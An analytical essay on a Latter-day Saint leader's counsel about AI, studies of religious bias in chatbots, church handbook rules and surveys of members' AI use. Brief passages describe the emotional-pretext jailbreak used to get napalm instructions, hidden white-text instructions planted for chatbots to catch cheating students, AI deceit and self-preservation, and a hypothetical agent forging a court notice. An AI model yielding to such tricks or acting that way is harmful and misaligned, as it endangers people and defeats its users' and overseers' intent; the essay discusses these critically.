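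Two of the examples that Wingate and colleagues printed also raise doubts about the scoring. In one, someone who had made a lot of mistakes in the past year asked what to do, and GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a therapist, a "spiritual advisor" or a mentor in cases of serious harm or overwhelming shame. The researchers present this as an answer with no religious content, although their rule gives full credit for any religious leader. In the other, GPT-5.4 said that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old. The answer was accurate, as Gong wants AI to be, but it got no credit because it left out creation narratives.

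Wingate and colleagues also concluded that models raise religion more readily for abstract questions, such as what happens after death, than for practical ones about grief or marriage. This would be important, since believers rely on religion in practical trouble. However, their results section lists grief among the topics where models mentioned religion more, while their discussion lists it among those where models mentioned it least. They may have grouped the questions differently in the two sections, but they do not explain the conflict.

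The study of religious conversion has a cleaner design. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another. They tested every pairing of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, in both directions, which produced 182 conversions and 3,640 responses. GPT-5.4 scored each response from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement), and its scores agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 responses.

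For each of 14 religious groups, the researchers compared a model's average score when the user wanted to join with its average when the user wanted to leave. They defined the model's asymmetry as the average size of this difference across the groups. A model that urged caution on everybody equally, or congratulated everybody equally, would score zero, but none of the 20 models did. All of them favoured joining Catholicism over leaving it, and leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses over joining them. Grok 4.20 had the highest asymmetry. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions in general, while the others tended to encourage them.

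Atheists and agnostics came near the bottom with Jehovah's Witnesses, so it is hard to see the models as simply secular. In an endnote to the Athens address, Gong wrote that some models still exhibit an "implicit atheist persona". In these results, models seldom bring up religion unasked, but on average they help atheists leave atheism more readily than they help believers adopt it. Wingate and colleagues suspect that nobody designed the behaviour, and they do not read their results as anti-religious bias. Wingate had not yet rerun the test on newer models when Kalman spoke to him.

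The remaining study, *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied* (Carty, Fulda and Reade, 2026), is a literature review of more than 12,000 papers on bias in language models. Gong said in Athens that fewer than 0.2% of them took religion as their main topic, which would be about two dozen papers. Such a small share is a good reason to do more research, but it doesn't measure how biased the models are.

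### Who decides what is accurate

In another endnote to the Rome address, Gong addressed who should define an accurate and respectful portrayal of a faith. He wrote that, in principle, individuals and groups should determine it for themselves. He allowed for exceptions, such as people who prey on children, whose portrayal may be "more accurate and less respectful than they prefer".

Accuracy and respect can also conflict in much milder cases. When a Protestant user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, GPT-5.4 warned of limited openness to dissent and of shunning. Witnesses might find that disrespectful, while former members might consider it the most useful part of the answer. Israelsen and colleagues decline to say whether such differences in treatment are bias, since religions do differ in their openness to new members, their demands on them and their exclusivity. Wingate was less cautious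 in the interview. He called uneven treatment indefensible, because anyone could list grievances against any religion, and guessed that developers had never checked their models for it. He may well be right about the developers. But if leaving one religion has worse consequences than leaving another, a model that described both accurately would still get an uneven score.

The criterion about deluge is a sensible compromise, because a model can report both what Witnesses say and what others say about them as long as it keeps the two apart. "Authorized sources" pose a harder problem, because not every faith has leaders who can issue an official position, as the Latter-day Saints and the Catholics do, and in any religion those who dissent from the official position are also members. Under Gong's pluralism criterion, the model would mention dissenters, but he does not say how much weight they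 should get.

Gong also responds to the fear that more religious content will turn into proselytizing. He says the evaluation does not favour any faith, or belief over unbelief, does not seek to convert anyone, and is "not an imposition of religion on AI". CEFE-AI (2026) says the same in its slides. There is no reason to doubt the intention, but the scoring could still encourage proselytizing. A model that recommended prayer in every answer would get a perfect score on the omission benchmark, and Gong told his audience in Rome that the evaluation should influence how developers build future models.

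Wingate would like something milder, a sentence in the chatbot's answer saying that there are religious perspectives on the question and offering to explore them. He and his colleagues say they want chatbots to judge better when religion is relevant, not to bring more of it into every answer. To test for that, they would have to include questions where few people expect religion and deduct points for bringing it up. Their 343 rated questions might already contain enough such questions.

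A mention may also be wrong. *JaleesBench* (2026) reports that the best model on a separate test of Islamic law answered only 68% of questions correctly and made things up in 21% of cases. *FaithfulBench* (2026) examines whether AI advice upholds the faith a user professes. That is closer to what worries many believers, but a user who is having doubts may not want a chatbot to uphold that faith.

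### Reasons, rules and the ability to pause

In Athens, Gong went beyond the portrayal of religion and proposed five principles for designing AI. Developers should protect human moral agency, give AI a moral compass, be open about what is real and what is not, preserve people's ability to pause, and reduce tendencies such as deceit, bias and self-preservation. He said protecting moral agency includes using AI to enhance a person's own effort and weighing efficiency against opportunities for individuals. He wanted the compass to contain several balanced values because a system with only one goal might pursue it absurdly far. His example was the well-known thought experiment about an AI that makes as many paper clips as possible.

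The principle about pausing comes from Ken Jennings, the *Jeopardy!* champion who lost to IBM's computer Watson and observed that, unlike Watson, he could hesitate. In Rome, Gong had treated this ability as an opening for grace and inspiration. In Athens, he applied the principle to people who are about to "push the button". In an endnote on autonomous weapons, he argued that the life-or-death decisions some people consider too fast for human involvement may be the ones that most need human judgment, since war is uncertain and automated fighting could escalate quickly. He concluded that programming the rules of engagement into a weapon is not enough, but he did not call for a ban.

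The ability to pause is useful only to someone who knows there is a decision to consider. Gong said in the same speech that agents can now work for days or weeks. A person who reads an agent's report on Friday had no chance to stop what it did on Tuesday, even with plenty of time to reflect. To preserve the pause, designers would have to decide which steps an agent may not take without asking, which Gong does not discuss.

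He also said that AI personas "need reasons—not only rules", and referred to Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. On this view, a list of prohibitions cannot cover every situation and does not inspire anybody to do good. Gong would draw the reasons from professional codes, peace treaties, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Nobel speeches, scripture and literature, including *Cinderella*. His own consortium is more critical of Anthropic's document. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in it or in OpenAI's equivalent, and Wingate said he would accept a policy he disagreed with if the companies wrote one down.

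One of Gong's endnotes contains a good argument for keeping some firm rules. People have tricked models into explaining how to make napalm by claiming to miss a dead aunt who comforted them by helping them make it. A model that reasons from compassion is easier to fool this way than one that never gives out the recipe. Gong accepts that guardrails are essential, but he also worries that a model might learn to distrust people who really are grieving.

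Gong wants AI to have a moral compass, though he says it cannot give independent moral guidance. An ordinary compass is not independent either. It is useful because it responds to a magnetic field that its maker did not invent, and Gong hopes that AI can respond in a similar way to what humanity has learned about goodness. But a magnetic field gives one north, while the traditions on his list disagree, so developers must still choose among them when they conflict.

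Gong's language sometimes implies that AI could have more than a compass. In Athens he said that AI "needs stable character for moral judgment", six months after saying that the church would try to avoid wording that suggests AI has judgment. In an endnote he wondered whether models might "(perhaps)" develop traits of virtuous character as they "learn by choice and decision". In Lehi's terms, choosing separates things that act from things that are acted upon. Gong probably means only that training changes how a model behaves, but Cannon, who thinks that AI might grow into moral agency, could cite the endnote in support.

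### Responsibility for what nobody intended

The account in Gong's September article makes it possible to hold developers accountable for the deceit and the will to power he warns of, even though nobody consciously put them in. Developers choose what to train on, how long to test and whether to release a system that, as Gong says, they do not really understand, and Latter-day Saints hold people accountable for their choices. Gong never sets out this argument, but he comes close when he says that nobody has to be an automotive engineer to want seat belts and airbags. Carmakers do not intend crashes, but the public still expects them to build cars that protect people in a crash.

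Users are responsible as well, most obviously when they lie to a model to get a recipe for napalm. When an AI agent acts for a user, it is harder to say how much of the responsibility is the user's. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to collect late rent, and it sends a tenant a forged court notice. The landlord set the goal, a developer trained the model, and a software firm connected it to the landlord's email. Each made choices that led to the forgery, but none chose to forge anything. Under Doctrine and Covenants 101, each would answer to God for their own carelessness, but the tenant still needs to know which of them to sue.

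Gong said in Athens that now is the time to "determine accountability for AI and AI agents". He did not propose a way to divide that accountability, and the church's 2024 accountability principle does not name a responsible person either.

Under his doctrine, though, the people behind the landlord's agent could not pass the blame to the software, because software that has no moral agency cannot be accountable for anything.

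Pope Leo XIV shares Gong's concern for human responsibility. The Vatican released Leo's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, the day before Gong spoke in Athens, where Gong cited it as addressing the same issues. Leo wrote that AI is not inherently evil but is also "not neutral", according to Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical* (2026). According to a commentary from Fudan University, his main concern is people giving up their role as moral agents, rather than machines becoming persons. Bednar had warned Latter-day Saints about much the same thing in 2024.

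Kalman thinks the pope wrote on behalf of humanity, while CEFE-AI treats religion as a special interest that wants better treatment. That description fits the consortium's first studies, which count mentions of religion and compare support for different faiths. It fits Gong less well, because most of his Athens principles would protect an atheist as much as a Latter-day Saint.

Neither the encyclical nor the consortium would help the landlord's tenant much. Brookings says the encyclical influences how people in the technology industry talk about AI but is unlikely to drive legislation. The consortium can give a model a low score, but it cannot order a developer to withdraw the model or compensate the tenant.

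## Counsel to church members and how they use AI, August 2025 to November 2026

Much of Gong's practical advice to members concerns the temptation to have a chatbot write their church talks. Local Latter-day Saint congregations have no professional clergy, so members take turns speaking at sacrament meeting, the main Sunday service, and a chatbot can write a passable talk in seconds.

### Talks, prayers and the argument from effort

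At BYU's Education Week on 19 August 2025, Gong said that "we will not grow spiritually" if AI writes members' talks or does their homework for seminary, the church's scripture classes for teenagers (The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, 2025). He also said AI could not replace their own effort in preparing lessons, prayers or blessings. He encouraged members to use AI to "enhance but not replace" their work, and left them to judge the difference.

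His reason is that effort matters in religious work, which extends the doctrine that revelation requires study. A member preparing a talk on forgiveness has to read scripture, think about someone she has not forgiven and decide what she believes. That work can change her, but she can deliver a talk written by a chatbot without doing any of it. In KSL's *BYU professor says AI can strengthen faith — if used the right way*, Tyler Griffin, associate dean of religious education at BYU, compares this to asking somebody else to do your push-ups.

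The comparison fits seminary homework best, because only the student needs the exercise. A talk also has an audience, which might learn more from a clear machine-written talk than from one a nervous teenager wrote. Alex Kirry, a broadcaster and father of seven, told KSL that his children teach classes far more often than he did at their age, even if they use AI. He also worried that they would get nothing out of the preparation. The argument from effort explains that loss, but Gong needs his further belief that inspiration comes through the speaker's work to show that the listeners lose anything.

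Prayer does not always require the effort of finding original words. The priest who blesses the bread at sacrament meeting recites a fixed text from scripture, and members regard it as a real prayer. The argument applies better to personal prayers, in which people have to work out what they want to tell God. In a blessing, the speaker lays his hands on someone's head and says what he believes God is prompting him to say, so the main objection to a machine-written blessing is that its words would not come from God, whatever the speaker might have learned by preparing.

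In November 2025 Gong asked speakers at general conference, the church's twice-yearly worldwide meeting, not to use AI for first drafts or final versions, Deseret News reported. He set no such rule for ordinary members. At the same event Kim B. Clark, a retired senior church leader, proposed an AI tutor for the church's students, in keeping with the argument from effort. Students would do the reading and write their essays themselves before the tutor gave feedback, though they could still use another chatbot.

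### The handbook's rules

The church added a section on AI to its General Handbook on 16 December 2025, as it announced in *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The section, which LDS365 reproduced in full, describes AI as helpful for research, editing, translation and similar tasks. Members should check its output for accuracy and must not use it to make or spread anything false, misleading, illegal or harmful. They should keep church records and confidential communications out of AI tools that the church does not provide or manage.

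On spiritual matters, the handbook mostly uses "cannot" rather than "should not". It says AI "cannot replace" the work and guidance that inspired talks, lessons, prayers and blessings require. A member could agree with this and still ask a chatbot for a first draft, then study it, pray about it and rewrite it. The handbook discourages her from skipping the work but leaves her to judge how much of it she has done.

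The church is firmer with its leaders, who should not rely on AI to advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters. A bishop who relied on a chatbot to advise a couple about their debts would go against the handbook, but the couple could ask the chatbot themselves. This difference makes some sense, since the couple would expect the bishop's own judgment and might follow his advice because of his office. But it leaves open what members should ask AI in private.

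### A real person

Gong addressed the private use of AI in an hour-long video that the church released on 7 June 2026. He asked viewers who felt tempted to confide more in a chatbot than in a parent, leader or friend to reach out "today, now" to "a real person who knows and loves you", according to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026). He had warned in Rome that sitting with a chatbot is really sitting alone.

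This is good advice for someone who has such a person, but a teenager may be confiding in a chatbot because she is afraid of what her parents or bishop will say. Joshua Coates, the creator of LDSBot, which answers questions about the church, said in November 2025 that its users seem to want a safe place to get preliminary answers before they speak to a leader. He has an interest in believing this, but if he is right, a chatbot can sometimes be a step towards the conversation Gong wants.

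In the video, Gong encouraged people to use AI for "logistics and drafts". He probably meant emails and similar tasks, though "drafts" could also include a Sunday talk. He discouraged emotional dependence on chatbots and said that people enter "a gray area" when they think AI can counsel them on which job to take or whom to marry. His rule for such decisions was "Let AI inform, but you decide with the Lord" (Deseret News, 2026).

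He invited viewers to set their own guidelines for using AI. According to Church News (2026), he also invited them to write down three truths about who they are, contact someone, perhaps with a handwritten message, and spend time in nature with their notifications silenced.

### Gong's advice to professors

Gong was more enthusiastic when he addressed BYU's faculty on 24 August 2026. He called AI one of the "greatest opportunities" for the university and the church's other schools, according to the Daily Herald's *We can embrace this opportunity* (2026). He encouraged professors to let students use it to sharpen their reasoning and deepen their experience of the real world. He doubted that students could learn to use AI if their teachers banned it completely. He also thought it was too early to promise a life of leisure, with everybody sipping lemonade in lounge chairs as in the film *WALL-E*.

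He warned the faculty against letting AI do students' work for them or encourage laziness, dependence and dishonesty. These faults can occur separately. A student who admits that a chatbot wrote her essay is honest, but she has not learned to write one. Another may work hard on every assignment and still be unable to start without AI. Gong has asked people not to claim credit for work done mainly by AI, but disclosure addresses only dishonesty, not laziness or dependence.

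Griffin first tried to catch students who used AI by hiding instructions in white text that a chatbot would read but a student would not see. It worked, but he felt like a policeman and disliked the "devilish role". He now tells students what they stand to lose, and suggests that they begin with their own questions before using AI to find relevant talks and scriptures. This approach depends on students wanting to learn. For those who don't, professors may have to change their assignments, as a speaker told the faculty in *The Aims and AI* (BYU Speeches).

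### What members find appropriate

Matthew Miles and Peter Cardon studied whether members were following this counsel. Miles is a political scientist at BYU-Idaho, another church university, and Cardon teaches business communication at the University of Southern California. They and a third author surveyed 1,797 Americans who described themselves as Latter-day Saints. The polling firm Centiment, which pays people to take surveys, collected responses in autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. BYU-Idaho students ran a snowball survey, in which participants recruit others, in autumn 2025 only. The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS leaders have warned against treating A.I. like God. Are members listening?* (2026) reported the results.

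The researchers divided members into three groups. The figures for an AI coach come from their first results, which Deseret News reported in November 2025.

| Group | Use of AI | Share of respondents | "Very active" in the church | Approve of an AI coach for spiritual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Saints | Throughout their religious lives, with few qualms | About a third | Nearly 60% | 69% |
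| Compartmentalizers | Often, but with clear boundaries around their faith | About 45% | 49% | 30% |
| Spiritual Skeptics | As little as possible | About a quarter | 40% | 19% |

Weighted by group size, approval of an AI coach is about 40%. That does not make Latter-day Saints unusual. Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* (2026) reports that 48% of practising Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually, though the research firm Barna asked a different question.

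Members became more accepting of AI between 2025 and 2026. The share who thought it appropriate to get AI advice on personal ethical dilemmas rose from about a quarter to 42%, and the share willing to discuss their worthiness with a chatbot rose from 17% to 29%. Worry about inaccurate information fell by 13 percentage points, worry about bias by 11 and worry about impersonation by 10. The Spiritual Skeptics group shrank noticeably.

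Even if each year's sample had only 300 people, chance alone would rarely produce rises as large as those for ethical advice and worthiness. But the samples may differ in more than the year. If the 2025 figures include the students' snowball sample, part of the change could come from leaving it out in 2026. The students probably recruited people like themselves, and young, active members tend to be more accepting of AI, so leaving them out might have made the rise look smaller. People who take online surveys for money may also be more comfortable with AI than other members are, which would raise the figures in both years.

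Approval rose between the two Centiment surveys, even though the church published its handbook section and Gong's video in that period. The counsel may still have had an effect, because approval might have risen further without it. Approval of using AI to write a church talk, which Gong and the handbook discourage most plainly, stayed near its 2025 level of 64%. The counsel may have kept it from rising, or most people may have already made up their minds. Deseret News described the 2025 question as asking about "preparing" a talk or lesson, so a member who approved with research or editing in mind would be agreeing with the handbook.

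The Tribune emphasized that more active members were more likely to embrace AI fully. The groups' sizes and activity levels suggest that about 38% of very active members are Silicon Saints, compared with 26% of everyone else. However, about 42% of very active members are Compartmentalizers, whose boundaries resemble the leaders' advice. Age may explain part of the pattern, since Silicon Saints tend to be younger and many Skeptics are baby boomers. The student sample could also have strengthened the pattern, because students at a church university are likely to be young, devout and used to AI.

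IBTimes UK's *Should You Confess Sins to AI?* (2026) and The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘Mormon Land’: Should you confess your sins to A.I.?* (2026), a podcast with Miles and Cardon, both mention confession in their headlines. Discussing worthiness is broader than confessing. A member might confess an affair to a chatbot or, before seeing her bishop, ask it what the church requires. The 29% could include people thinking of either.

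### Religious people and AI advice

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link between religion and openness to AI among Americans in general. Its two studies, in March and September 2025, asked a total of 695 people how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from chatbots. People who prayed and attended more also sought this advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how often people sought it. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics, so age alone is unlikely to explain it.

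The researchers then tested possible explanations for the link. The most important was that religious people more often seek moral advice from many non-religious sources, such as other people, and AI is another such source. Religious participants also tended to see chatbots as more authoritative on moral questions, which explained a smaller part of the link. Neither a general respect for authority nor a tendency to see AI as humanlike explained any more of it once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

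These explanations are less certain than the correlation. The researchers measured everything at one time, so they could not tell what caused what. They also used the same seven-point scale for how often people consulted AI and how often they consulted others, and some participants may have chosen high numbers whatever the question. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and did not report results for Latter-day Saints separately.

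Still, Zheng and colleagues think AI adds to religious people's other sources of moral advice rather than replacing them. In their second study, the link between religious practice and asking AI was stronger among people with better access to other advisers, although this did not hold for other measures of religiosity or interest in AI advice. The findings suggest that Gong may be worrying about the wrong members if he thinks of chatbot users mainly as people with nobody to talk to. However, Zheng and colleagues did not follow anyone over time to see whether people talked less often with friends or clergy.

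### Whether asking for advice surrenders agency

Suppose a member gets a job offer that would require her to work on Sundays. She could ask a chatbot for information, such as what church leaders have taught about the Sabbath. She could ask it for advice on whether to take the job. Or she could delegate the decision to an AI agent, which would accept or decline the offer for her.

Information can strengthen her agency, and advice does not take it away any more than a bishop's counsel would. If she delegates the decision, she is still accountable for it but gives up the chance to weigh this job against her Sundays.

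But she can hand over the decision without noticing. She has done so if she would accept whatever the chatbot recommended, regardless of its reasons, even though she sends the reply herself. Gong's instruction to let AI inform but to decide with the Lord rules this out. Oliver Cowdery's lesson suggests reaching a view before asking, so that she would at least know if the chatbot had changed her mind.

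Miles and Cardon's question about ethical dilemmas measured approval of advice, and their question about worthiness measured willingness to have a conversation, which might involve information, advice or neither. Like CEFE-AI's survey of what US adults expect from an answer, both questions measured attitudes rather than behaviour, so they don't show how many members consulted AI or left a decision to it. Zheng and colleagues asked how often people seek advice but do not claim that people follow it. To study delegation, researchers could have members write down a decision and their reasons, consult a chatbot, and then explain why they had or had not changed their minds.

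AI can also influence people who never ask it for advice. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a writing assistant shifted users' views on social issues by suggesting biased ways to finish their sentences. The church lists editing among AI's helpful uses, and Gong puts advice about jobs and marriage in a grey area. But accepting a chatbot's edits to her talk on forgiveness could change how a member thinks about forgiveness, even if she only wanted help with the writing.
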